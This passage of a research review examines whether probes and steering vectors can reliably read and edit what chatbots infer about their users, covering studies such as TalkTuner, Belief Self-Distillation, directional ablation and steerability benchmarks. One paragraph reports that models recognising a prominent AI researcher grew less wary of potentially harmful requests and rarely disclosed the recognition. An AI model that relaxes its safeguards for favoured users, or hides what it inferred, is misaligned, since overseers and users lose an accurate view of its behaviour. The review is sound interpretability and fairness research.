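| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Random guessing across the 13 attributes would score at most about 0.34, so the probes trained on explicit cues were nearly useless on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations worked noticeably better on explicit cues. A model's internal state after processing "I'm a woman" evidently differs somewhat from its state after inferring the same thing from a conversation, or at least a linear probe trained on the first state barely works on the second.

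For natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated its preferred answer as correct. The 0.70 therefore measures agreement with the model's own answers, not with the user's true attributes. More than half of their "natural" corpus also consisted of adversarial prompts, which are not typical of everyday chat. TalkTuner's training data lie somewhere between the two conditions, because the role-played users hinted at their attributes more often than they stated them. The result is a good reason to distrust TalkTuner's 98% outside role-play, but we can't infer from it how far the figure would drop.

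*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence about real people. It used two collections of conversations whose human participants had reported details such as their age, gender and education. One of them, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best macro-F1 scores were around 0.4 with all the groups included, and around 0.7 when the probe had to separate only two groups of equal size, where random guessing would score 0.5.

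We can't yet conclude that these models infer little about their users. The ceiling, in Garg's terms, may be low, because three-quarters of the conversations in the second collection began with one of 560 set prompts, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry, and no reader could tell much about a person from that. A model could also form a definite but wrong view of the user, which a probe trained on the truth would miss. Still, a display that has to show who the user is will often be wrong, and its designers can't promise otherwise based on role-played data.

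The display may also mislead before the conversation has given any clues. Holmov and colleagues found that the user representations in their study clustered tightly around an average, which they read as the model's default user. In all three models, this default was male, European and middle-income, although the probes' confidence was not very high for any of these traits. A panel could therefore show "unknown" for gender while the model's representation of the user already favored male.

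### Asking the model

A panel that can't be guaranteed to be right about the user might still show what the model has inferred. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to assign an age group, gender, education level and four other attributes to the people who wrote the PRISM conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency. On education, it scored 33, compared with about 60 for always naming the most common level. It named "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

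*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, an informal study of the small model Llama-3.2-3B, found a wide gap between probe results and the model's stated answers. On 600 of TalkTuner's age conversations, some of the age probes were about 95% accurate, but when asked for the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". The study interprets this gap as knowledge that the model has but can't report. But Garg's baseline reaches 98% accuracy on TalkTuner's age data using word counts alone, so the probes may instead have learned from their labels a distinction that the model never made.

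A model's answer also depends on how the question is asked. Holmov and colleagues used at least four versions of each multiple-choice question and rotated the options, because models tend to choose options in some positions more often than others. The average over all of these is a reasonable definition of the model's stated belief, but the researchers chose that definition.

Transluce, a research lab that studies the internals of AI models, has tried to identify these beliefs without relying on asking the model directly. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that take a model's activations and report what it has inferred about the user. They were worried about cases such as a chatbot inferring that a user is paranoid and then reinforcing the user's unfounded fears. They report that the decoder did better than direct questioning,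 worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internals. The last finding matters most for a control panel because it connects the decoder's output to the model's behavior.

Anthropic describes a related method on its Transformer Circuits Thread. One copy of a Claude model turns activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The descriptions include user traits such as gender. A panel built this way wouldn't need a fixed list of attributes. But Anthropic says the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A good reconstruction also shows only that the description captures what is in the activations, and the model might not use that information when it writes the answer.

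Transluce's later work shows why a fixed list is a problem. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model works out who it is talking to. This is often easy, since coding tools such as Claude Code show the model the user's email address, and models can recognize some authors by their style. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher, or someone from certain AI organizations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behavior. The effects varied considerably between models and individuals. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models rarely mentioned that they had recognized anyone. Asking the model would therefore often miss this inference, as would a panel limited to age, gender, education and class.

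### Topic as a stand-in for the user

Demographic inferences may also have little effect on most answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question to the end of the same real conversations, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. They used 50 questions in each of five areas and averaged the answers for each conversation.

Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two furthest-apart groups averaged only $342 and never exceeded $883. Between individual conversations, the gap could reach $20,000. The best predictor of the recommendation was usually the topic of the conversation. Salary figures were higher for people who had been discussing luxury travel and lower for those who had been discussing budgets or job hunting.

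They also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. These are the average differences in the salary that Gemma recommended:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, and changing the group adds $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains even when both match. PRISM's topics are coarse, with only 22 clusters. The other collection had much finer topics, and a regression on topic and other features there explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice, with the topics as the strongest predictors.

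Conversation topics vary with users' demographics. Younger users talk more about job hunting, which helps explain why they get slightly lower salary figures. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 15% at the median. A young user who sees "young" on a panel next to disappointing salary advice might blame the label, but if the advice is lower because he is job hunting, changing the label may not help him.

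This doesn't refute user models, however, because the study compared the advice with users' actual groups. It didn't measure whether the topic affected the advice through the model's guesses about the user, right or wrong. The regressions would look the same whether a question about luxury travel got a higher figure because the model inferred that the user was rich or because the word "luxury" pushed up any number that followed, with no view of the user involved.

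In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) varied how a model learns about its user. They gave seven models the same questions with six kinds of cue, including a name, an explicit statement and an earlier conversation written by a real person from the user's group. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute, human conversations in 9, and names in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a chat) in only 1. Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in just two of the nine cases where human conversations produced them. Older users, for example, got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only if the prompt stated their age.

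Weeber and colleagues conclude that models don't directly connect a person's conversation to their internal representation of labels such as "woman" or "Black". This fits the poor transfer that Holmov and colleagues found, but Weeber and colleagues inferred it from the models' answers and didn't look at activations. They used only five conversations per group and didn't control the content, so some of the nine differences could be due to topic. Models may also treat "I am 60" as a request for tailored advice, and an old conversation isn't such a request. A panel whose probe was trained on people who declare their gender might display, and perhaps edit, something that is barely active when the model is guessing.

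### Why a readable inference may not be a used one

Suppose a model holds two numbers, g for the user's gender and t for the topic, and that in ordinary conversations they always happen to be equal. Three models compute a score for their answers in different ways:

- Model A uses 3t.
- Model B uses 3g.
- Model C uses 1.5t + 1.5g.

In all three models, a probe reads g perfectly and g predicts the answer perfectly. Ordinary conversations can't distinguish the models, however many we collect, because t changes whenever g does. If we leave t at 1 and set g to 5 by hand, model B gives 15 and C gives 9, but A still gives 3, which shows that it never used the gender it had stored.

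Real attributes are never so perfectly correlated, but the difficulty is the same. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like the man with the dresses, in which the panel was wrong about the person but matched how the chatbot was treating them. That is encouraging, and it is what we would expect if the panel's reading influenced the answers, but also if the same words in the conversation had influenced both.

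Researchers can also intervene by changing the user's words. If replacing "my husband" with "my wife" changes the advice, the advice depends on the wording. But the replacement changes everything the model computes from those words, so it can't show that the advice depended on the inference shown in the panel. To test that, researchers have to edit the model's representation while keeping the conversation the same.

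Researchers also have to choose the right edit. If adding a large vector changes the model's answers, later layers respond to that direction, but the direction may not have been behind the original answer, especially if the edit pushes the probe's reading far beyond its normal range. To test that, researchers can remove the displayed inference, or set it to a value it takes in ordinary conversations with other users, and see whether the original answer changes. TalkTuner uses separate probes for reading and steering, so pinning an attribute could work even if the bar beside it displayed something the model wasn't using.

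## Experiments that edit a model's inferences about its user

Pinning an attribute on TalkTuner's panel changes the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues showed this by steering the model in opposite directions on the same question and checking whether a judge could match each answer to its direction. Other groups have since tried similar edits on conversations full of cues that contradicted the edit, trained better steering vectors, and removed attributes instead of setting them. Most of these edits changed their target at least some of the time. Only two of the five studies described here checked whether the edits also changed how the model treated the user in other respects, and in both they often did.

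### Opposite settings, same question

For each of the panel's four attributes, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute. One of the questions for gender was "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" Llama-2-Chat-13B answered every question twice, once under each of two contrasting settings, such as male and female or adolescent and older adult. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the two settings, and the edit counted as successful if the match was correct.

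| Attribute | Steering with control probes | Steering with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The baseline for these rates is 0.5, because a judge who guessed at random which answer came from which setting would be right half the time. Even the lowest rate, 24 of 30, would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But 30 questions are too few to show that a control almost never fails. A control that worked on only 95% of such questions would still get a perfect score about a fifth of the time.

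Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same conversations with the same method, and moved the activations equally far with each. The probes differ only in where the researchers read the activations. The control probes steered better, although they read the attributes slightly less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that they steered better because their training covered the users' own, very varied requests, while the reading probes' training covered only the task of naming the attribute.

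Some of the changes affected the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A user who pinned their status to "lower" to get cheaper suggestions might not realize that this also changed what the chatbot said about which flights exist.

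The test is easier to pass than the success rates suggest. GPT-4 only had to distinguish the two answers, so a pair could pass even if one setting had no effect. Holmov and colleagues found that three newer models already treat an unidentified user as male. In such a model, pinning "male" might change nothing, but the answers would still be easy to distinguish as long as pinning "female" worked. A question about hairstyles also contains nothing that would conflict with either setting.

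GPT-4 judged only the attribute the researchers had set, which is the main gap for the entanglement objection. The "upper class" answer still counted as a success if it also assumed that the user had a degree. The test therefore couldn't check the researchers' assumption that the attributes are independent.

### When the conversation contradicts the setting

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested the same steering method in a harder setting, on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their scripted conversations, a simulated user states a demographic group and then spends six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design. The models' inferences often followed the stereotype instead of the stated group. Even in Llama 3.1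 8B, which retained stated attributes best, the probes assigned some users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Neplenbroek and colleagues took their steering vectors from probes trained on short introductions that either stated the user's group or gave no demographic information. They avoided role-played conversations like TalkTuner's because those convey attributes largely through stereotypes, which the probes could learn. They then steered each model toward the group the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the model rated that group as the most likely way to finish "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. It also named the user's group more often when answering questions.

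This is good evidence that a pin can hold against ordinary contrary cues. The scoring is less convincing, because it counted an answer as correct if the user's group was the only group the answer mentioned. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the answers mentioned the group more often, until they consisted of nothing else. An answer that just said "male" would count as correct, even though it wouldn't help a man who wanted clothing advice.

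The method did much worse for users who wanted the model to make no guess. The probes had a "no information" class, trained on introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." When a user had not stated a group, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried steering toward this class to counter the stereotypes. For some attributes, this made the model less likely to name the stereotyped group in the test sentence, but the model generally mentioned that group more often when it gave advice or wrote stories.

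They don't explain why. One likely reason is that the edit adds to the activations without removing anything. Whatever the model had computed from a user's fondness for miso soup would still be there, alongside a signal associated with bland introductions. If so, a panel can't treat "unknown" as another value to steer toward.

### Training a vector to change the answer

A probe learns to predict an attribute, and nothing in its training rewards it for changing what the model does. Holmov and colleagues trained for the change directly. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and leaves the weights of both unchanged:

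1. The model answers multiple-choice questions about the user with the conversation in front of it. The researchers record the probabilities, such as 80% male and 20% female.
2. The teacher processes the conversation. A trainable "read map" compresses its activations at one layer into 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, there were 4,096 to begin with.
3. The student gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation.
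4. A trainable "write map" expands the 128 numbers into a full-sized vector and adds it to the student's activations.
5. Training adjusts the two maps until the student's probabilities come close to the recorded ones.

If A is the read map and B the write map, the 128 numbers are v = Ah, where h is the teacher's activations, and the student's activations increase by Bv. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the recorded probabilities p:

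Σ p ln(p/q)

If the recorded probabilities are 80% and 20% and the student outputs 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Because the student doesn't receive the conversation, its only information about this user comes from the 128 numbers.

To change an inference from male to female, the researchers averaged these 128 numbers over conversations in which the model favored "male", did the same for "female", and took the difference. They scaled the result to length 1, passed it through the write map and added it to the model's activations at a chosen strength. For comparison, they applied the same recipe to the raw activations, which is ordinary steering, and also tried random vectors. Each model underwent 86 kinds of edit, with 50 conversations per edit. These are the flip rates:

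| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The write map accounts for much of the improvement. Holmov and colleagues compared the trained map with a random map that preserved the vector's length. The trained map did better on 85 of the 86 edits in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen.

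Llama's 78% is easily the best of the three results. On the five social and demographic attributes, including gender, education and income, the flip rate averaged 79% in Llama, 59% in Qwen and 50% in OLMo. Changing the inferred continent worked 18% of the time in Qwen. The researchers reported each method at its best strength, excluding strengths that left more than 15% of conversations without a usable answer. Some flips were probably easy, because a conversation qualified for the test if the model's original answer led by as little as five percentage points.

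The comparison with ordinary steering is also somewhat unfair. Holmov and colleagues trained the write map to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then scored it on similar questions, while ordinary steering had no such training. For ordinary replies, they show examples of an edit changing a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but they don't give a success rate. We also can't use the 21% to estimate how often TalkTuner's pins work, because ordinary steering was applied at one layer here and TalkTuner steers at ten.

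### What flips along with the target

In Llama, the edits also flipped the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average, so a user who changed one inference would typically change more than four others. That rate is higher than the 21% of the time that ordinary steering flipped its target. The comparison is loose, because an unrequested change presumably counts whatever the new answer is, whereas a flip of the target counts only if the new answer is the chosen one.

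Some of these changes may be reasonable. If an edit makes the model treat a user as hostile, it makes sense for the model to treat her as angry too. Others may come from any disturbance to the activations, since random vectors flipped the target 13% of the time. Holmov and colleagues give only the average leakage, so we can't tell how much of it is of either kind.

They do show that four of the 13 attributes are almost impossible to set separately. The steering vectors for these changes point in nearly the same direction in all three models, with a mean cosine of 0.91:

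- from adversarial to benign intent
- from skepticism to trust in AI
- from low to high tolerance for the AI's errors
- from a hostile to a conversational style

By the earlier arithmetic, making one of these vectors perpendicular to one of the others would leave about 17% of its effect (1 − 0.91²). A user who steered the model toward inferring that she distrusts AI would therefore also steer it toward treating her as adversarial. That could make it more likely to refuse her requests, because refusals depend on the same axis.

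This cluster can explain only a little of the leakage, though. At most 12 of the 86 edits targeted one of the four attributes. Even if those edits had always flipped the other three, they would contribute only about 3.5 points to the 37% average. So most of the leakage must involve attributes outside the cluster, including ones with no obvious reason to change together.

### Removing one cue and keeping another

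Holmov and colleagues measured leakage as a check on their method. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied selectivity in its own right, asking whether they could stop a model from responding to one demographic cue while it still responded to another in the same conversation.

In one study, GPT-4o wrote sets of matching dialogues. One version contained cues, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, while another covered the same topics with neutral details. Neither version named a demographic group. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films, and GPT-4o tagged each recommended film as associated with a particular group or as neutral. Cues suggesting that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models in the study, while cues suggesting that the user was white changed no model's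 recommendations.

To choose where to edit, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the cued dialogue into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the model's next-word probabilities toward those in the cued dialogue. They then averaged the difference in activations between cued and neutral dialogues to get a direction for race, gender or age, and subtracted the part that overlapped with the direction for the other cue in the conversation. They applied directional ablation at a few layers while the model wrote its list.

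They tested three models on three pairs of attributes, removing each attribute in a pair in turn, for 18 settings in total. The share of films tagged for the target attribute fell significantly in seven settings. In three of those seven, the share for the other attribute stayed the same. The table shows six of the seven, with those three first.

| Model | Cues present | Attribute removed | Change in its share of films | Change in the other's share |
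|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | race, gender | gender | −0.169 | +0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | gender, age | gender | −0.039 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B | race, gender | race | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | gender, age | age | −0.024 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | race, age | race | −0.130 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | gender, age | gender | −0.030 | −0.128 |

The seventh was Qwen with race and gender cues, where removing race lowered its share by 0.092.

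The first Mistral result is the best evidence in any of these studies that an edit can be selective. In a list of five films, a fall of 0.169 means nearly one fewer gender-tagged film, while the number of race-tagged films hardly changed. The Llama result is much weaker, at about one film in every seven lists, and its p-value of 0.02 isn't impressive given that the researchers tested 18 settings and picked the best of several strengths in each. In Qwen, race-related and age-related content fell together, and the attempt to remove gender removed four times as much age-related content as gender-related content.

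The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers relabeled 90 of the films without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets matched on 93% of the race labels and 83% of the gender labels, but on only 63% of the age labels. The results for age are therefore the least trustworthy, including those that show age changing when the target was another attribute.

### Deleting an attribute and pushing past it

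Yan and colleagues' ablation has its own strength, α. If the activations have a reading r along the chosen direction, the edit changes it to

(1 − α) × r

With α = 1, the reading becomes zero, which is ablation in the usual sense. With α = 5, a reading of 2 becomes −8, so the edit reverses the attribute and makes it four times as strong.

The researchers tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and reported the one that lowered the target's share of films the most. For the best Mistral result, this was 5. With exact deletion (α = 1), the share of gender-tagged films fell by only 0.009 instead of 0.169, and the fall was no longer significant. Only three of the 18 settings show a significant fall at α = 1, and they include none of the three selective cases. So the clearest selective edit pushes the model hard in the opposite direction. A user might be happy with the resulting films, but "Ignore my gender"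 would be an inaccurate label for a button that made this edit.

Strong edits also changed much of the rest of the list. The new recommendations overlapped with the old ones by 76% to 89% at α = 1, depending on the model, but by only 39% to 59% at α = 5. General ability declined only slightly. Accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 5, so MMLU scores evidently don't reflect many of the changes in a model's film recommendations.

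Yan and colleagues compared ablation with telling the model to ignore demographics. They mainly used a second measure, based on the films' plot summaries, of how far the recommendations moved away from those that the cue alone would produce. By this measure, ablation did at least as well as the instruction in 16 of the 18 settings and up to 9.2 times as well in Qwen. But that largest ratio compares a shift of 0.055 with one of 0.006, and in the same setting the share of age-tagged films didn't fall significantly. The researchers point out that this measure also can't show selectivity, because any change moves the list away from what either cue would produce.

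The results for tagged films are more mixed. With race and gender cues in Mistral, the instruction slightly raised the share of gender-tagged films (+0.022), while ablation greatly reduced it. In Llama, the instruction lowered that share by 0.076, and ablation raised it slightly (+0.014). The instruction also did better than ablation for age in Llama. A user would therefore need to know which model she was talking to before choosing between the instruction and ablation.

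### Cues that compete in the answer

The effects of two cues on a model's activations roughly add up. Yan and colleagues approximated the effect of a mixed dialogue as a weighted sum of the effects of its two cues. For race and gender in Llama, the best-fitting weights averaged 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender, where exact addition would give 1 for each. Across all the models and pairs of cues, however, the best fit left 30% to 42% of the mixed effect unexplained.

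Two cues together changed the recommendations themselves 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. In Llama, for instance, cues suggesting a Black woman raised the share of race-tagged films by 0.216 but the share of gender-tagged films by only 0.028. Cues suggesting a Black man raised the race-tagged share by only 0.004 and the gender-tagged share by 0.140. Yan and colleagues suggest that in a list of five films, those that reflect one cue can crowd out those that reflect the other.

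If that is right, a control could cause leakage even if its edit to the activations changed only the intended attribute. Removing age-related films leaves slots to fill, and gender-related films may fill some of them. This might be what happened in Mistral when the researchers removed age and the share of gender-tagged films rose by 0.027. Engineers who checked only the activations would miss this leakage.

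### Resetting to the midpoint

The most consistent suppression comes from a hiring study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave four open models résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This worked in simple prompts, where the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates stayed within about 2%. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11%. Wherever such gaps appeared, they favored Black and female candidates.

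Karvonen and Marks removed these gaps with affine concept editing, a variant of ablation. It sets the reading along a direction to m, the midpoint between the two groups' average readings, instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (v·h − m)v

In the earlier example, v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and the reading is 2. If the average reading is 5 for men and 1 for women, the midpoint is 3, so the edit gives h′ = (2.6, 1.8), which has a reading of 3. Plain ablation would set the reading to 0, which is below even the women's average. Zero can therefore be an extreme value rather than a neutral one, which may partly explain why plain ablation badly damaged two Gemma-3 models in the researchers' early trials. The researchers themselves suspect that these models were more sensitive because their activations are unusually large.

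The researchers edited race and gender together, at every layer and every token. The remaining gaps were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 and 0.5 points in two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models. In settings that had shown little bias before the edit, the overall rate of interview offers changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit also worked when the model had to infer race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership in an alumni network for either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference, even though its directions came from short invented scenarios that signaled race by name. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated attributes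 were nearly useless on natural conversations. A direction may work well enough to suppress an attribute but still be poor at detecting it, although a college name is also a much stronger clue than most conversations offer.

This result doesn't carry over directly to a control panel. The models were judging applicants described in a document, and they may represent the person they are talking to differently. The researchers always edited race and gender together, so they couldn't tell whether editing one would change the other. They also didn't check whether the models' inferences about age or class changed. Someone using a control on her own conversation would care about individual decisions, but the researchers measured the gap between group averages. An edit could reverse many individual decisions and still leave that gap near zero if the reversals balanced out across the groups.

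### Suppression and selectivity

Yan and colleagues conclude that "suppression is more reliable than selectivity", and the other studies mostly fit this pattern. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in every setting they tried, but their task didn't require keeping one attribute while removing the other. In Llama, Holmov and colleagues could usually flip the attribute they chose, but they also flipped many others.

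Suppression is probably easier because many different edits can stop a model from giving a stereotyped answer, including clumsy ones that change half the list of films. A selective edit has to do the same without changing the model's other inferences about the user, which gets harder as steering strength increases. Selective edits worked in Mistral, so leakage isn't inevitable. But the same method failed to separate race from age in Qwen, and nothing in these studies would have let a designer predict which model could be edited selectively.

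The evidence for this pattern is still limited to two studies, which together tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One study used multiple-choice answers and the other used film tags. Suppression was also unreliable in absolute terms. Yan and colleagues reduced the tagged content in fewer than half of their settings, and in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, steering toward "no information" made the models mention stereotyped groups more often. Suppression worked best when researchers removed or reset a direction instead of adding one, and when the model only had to answer yes or no.

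If the man who kept getting dresses only wants menswear, steering has a reasonably good chance of working, since setting an attribute to a definite value worked in most of these tests. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether this would also change the chatbot's inferences about his age or budget.

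## Benchmarks: how often steering works from prompt to prompt, and how it compares with instructions

Most of the success rates so far are averages, which don't show whether a control helps a little on every prompt or works very well on some and has the opposite of the intended effect on others. Researchers have to score each prompt separately to find out.

### A good average with reversals in it

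To measure steerability, researchers give the model a question with two possible answers, one of which matches the setting the user chose. The model gives each answer a score called a logit. The matching answer's logit minus the other's is m, which the logistic function converts into the probability of the matching answer. Researchers run the same prompt at several steering strengths and fit a straight line to m against strength. The slope of the line is the prompt's steerability. If m is −2, 1 and 4 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 3. A slope of zero means steering had no effect, and a negative slope means it pushed the model away from the chosen setting.

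In this invented example, a designer tests two controls on ten prompts each:

| | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on prompts 1–6 | +2 | +4 |
| Slope on prompts 7–10 | +2 | −1 |
| Mean slope | +2 | +2 |
| Reversed prompts | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Suppose the model starts out undecided and the user steers at strength 1. Control A raises the probability of the chosen answer to 88% on all ten prompts. Control B raises it to 98% on six prompts and lowers it to 27% on the other four. A user whose prompts were all like those four would be better off without Control B. Averaging m over all ten prompts before fitting the line doesn't reveal these failures, because the resulting slope equals the mean of the ten separate slopes.

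### Reversals in 40 sets of questions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study systematically how steering's effect varies from prompt to prompt. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an AI assistant's own character, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They didn't test what a model infers about its user, so their results are evidence about the steering method but not directly about a control panel.

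For each set, they ran the model on every training question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activations at the answer. They used the average difference between the paired activations as the steering vector. They then tested the vector on new questions from the same set, adding it at one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

These were easy conditions because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Even so, steerability varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering pushed the model's answers the wrong way.

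Part of the cause was a trivial matter of formatting. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", but steering still worked better in some sets when the target answer was "A" and in others when it was "B". This difference explained much of the variation between questions in some sets, while in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Correcting for a model's general bias toward one letter wouldn't fix the problem, because the letter affected how far steering moved the answer rather than where the answer started. How well a pin on a control panel works could depend on equally irrelevant features of a prompt, and the user would have no way of noticing.

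Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They reused vectors built without those instructions. The sets that had steered well before mostly still did. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 would mean the sets stayed in the same order. But steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. It also tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behavior more, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46).

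That pattern is discouraging for anyone trying to correct an AI's inference. People use the control when the conversation has already led the model toward the wrong conclusion, which is when its unsteered behavior is likely to differ most from what the designers saw in testing.

A reversal in these tests means only that the odds moved the wrong way, and the model may still have given the same answer. Tan and colleagues also list the multiple-choice format and the use of only two models as limitations. But reversals aren't limited to their way of building vectors. Braun cites a 2024 comparison in which Brumley and colleagues found similarly variable results with two other kinds of vector.

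### Why some behaviors steer badly

Braun tried to explain the reversals, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these sets. He built each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts didn't help much. The share of reversals stayed between 29% and 43% across the seven prompt styles.

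In the six sets that steered best, the mean shift in m was between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on the style of training prompt, which is enough to multiply the odds of the target answer by 8 to 23. But steering still shifted m the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions.

Two measurements of the training activations predicted which sets would steer well. Each training question gives one difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The first measurement, directional agreement, is how closely the differences point the same way. When their directions vary, they partly cancel and the average is shorter. Two differences of length 2 have an average of length 2 if they point the same way, but only length 1 if they lie 120 degrees apart.

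When all the differences have the same length,

length of one difference / length of the steering vector = 1 / (mean cosine between the differences and the vector)

Braun found that this ratio was around 2 in the sets that steered best and above 4 in those that steered worst. If the lengths are roughly equal, the mean cosines are about 0.5 and below 0.25. So even in the best sets, the steering vector was typically about 60 degrees away from the direction for an individual question.

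The second predictor is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / √(average of the two variances)

For example, the two groups might be bell-shaped, with averages of −1 and 1. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. In the second case, a push that moves one group's average onto the other's still leaves many examples on the wrong side.

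A probe's accuracy could be a misleading substitute, even though a probe also separates groups. In Braun's results, classifiers trained on the same activations separated the two answers completely, even for a set that steered badly. This was almost certain to happen because Braun tested the classifiers on the 1,000 examples used to train them, and a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can nearly always separate 1,000 points, however they are labeled.

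Braun considers four hypotheses about why steering fails:

- Steering pushes the activations outside the range that later layers normally process, or the vector is entangled with other features. Either problem should get worse as the strength increases.
- Adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation to turn the model's representation of one behavior into its representation of the other.
- Different prompts need different strengths, so a setting that suits one prompt does too little or too much on another.
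- The geometry depends on the context, so a direction that is right for the training prompts is wrong for a new topic or style.

Braun favors the second explanation. The lengths of the activation differences varied by similar proportions in the sets that steered well and the sets that steered badly, which counts against the third explanation. Steering strength also seems unlikely to cause reversals, because a stronger push normally makes the reversal worse when a prompt's slope is negative.

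But low directional agreement is as consistent with the fourth hypothesis as with the second. If the right direction changes with the context, the training differences will point in different directions, and no fixed vector will fit them all. An edit that adapts to the current activations could address both problems. The first hypothesis remains open, because Braun didn't measure entanglement or check whether the steered activations were unusual. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one steering method.

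### Steering against prompting and finetuning

Whether a designer should avoid steering because of these failures depends on how well the alternatives work. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with finetuning, which trains the model further. The task was to make Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, work a given concept into its replies. The tests covered 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two sizes of the model.

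A language model acting as judge rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

AxBench also tested how well many of the methods detected a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

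| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
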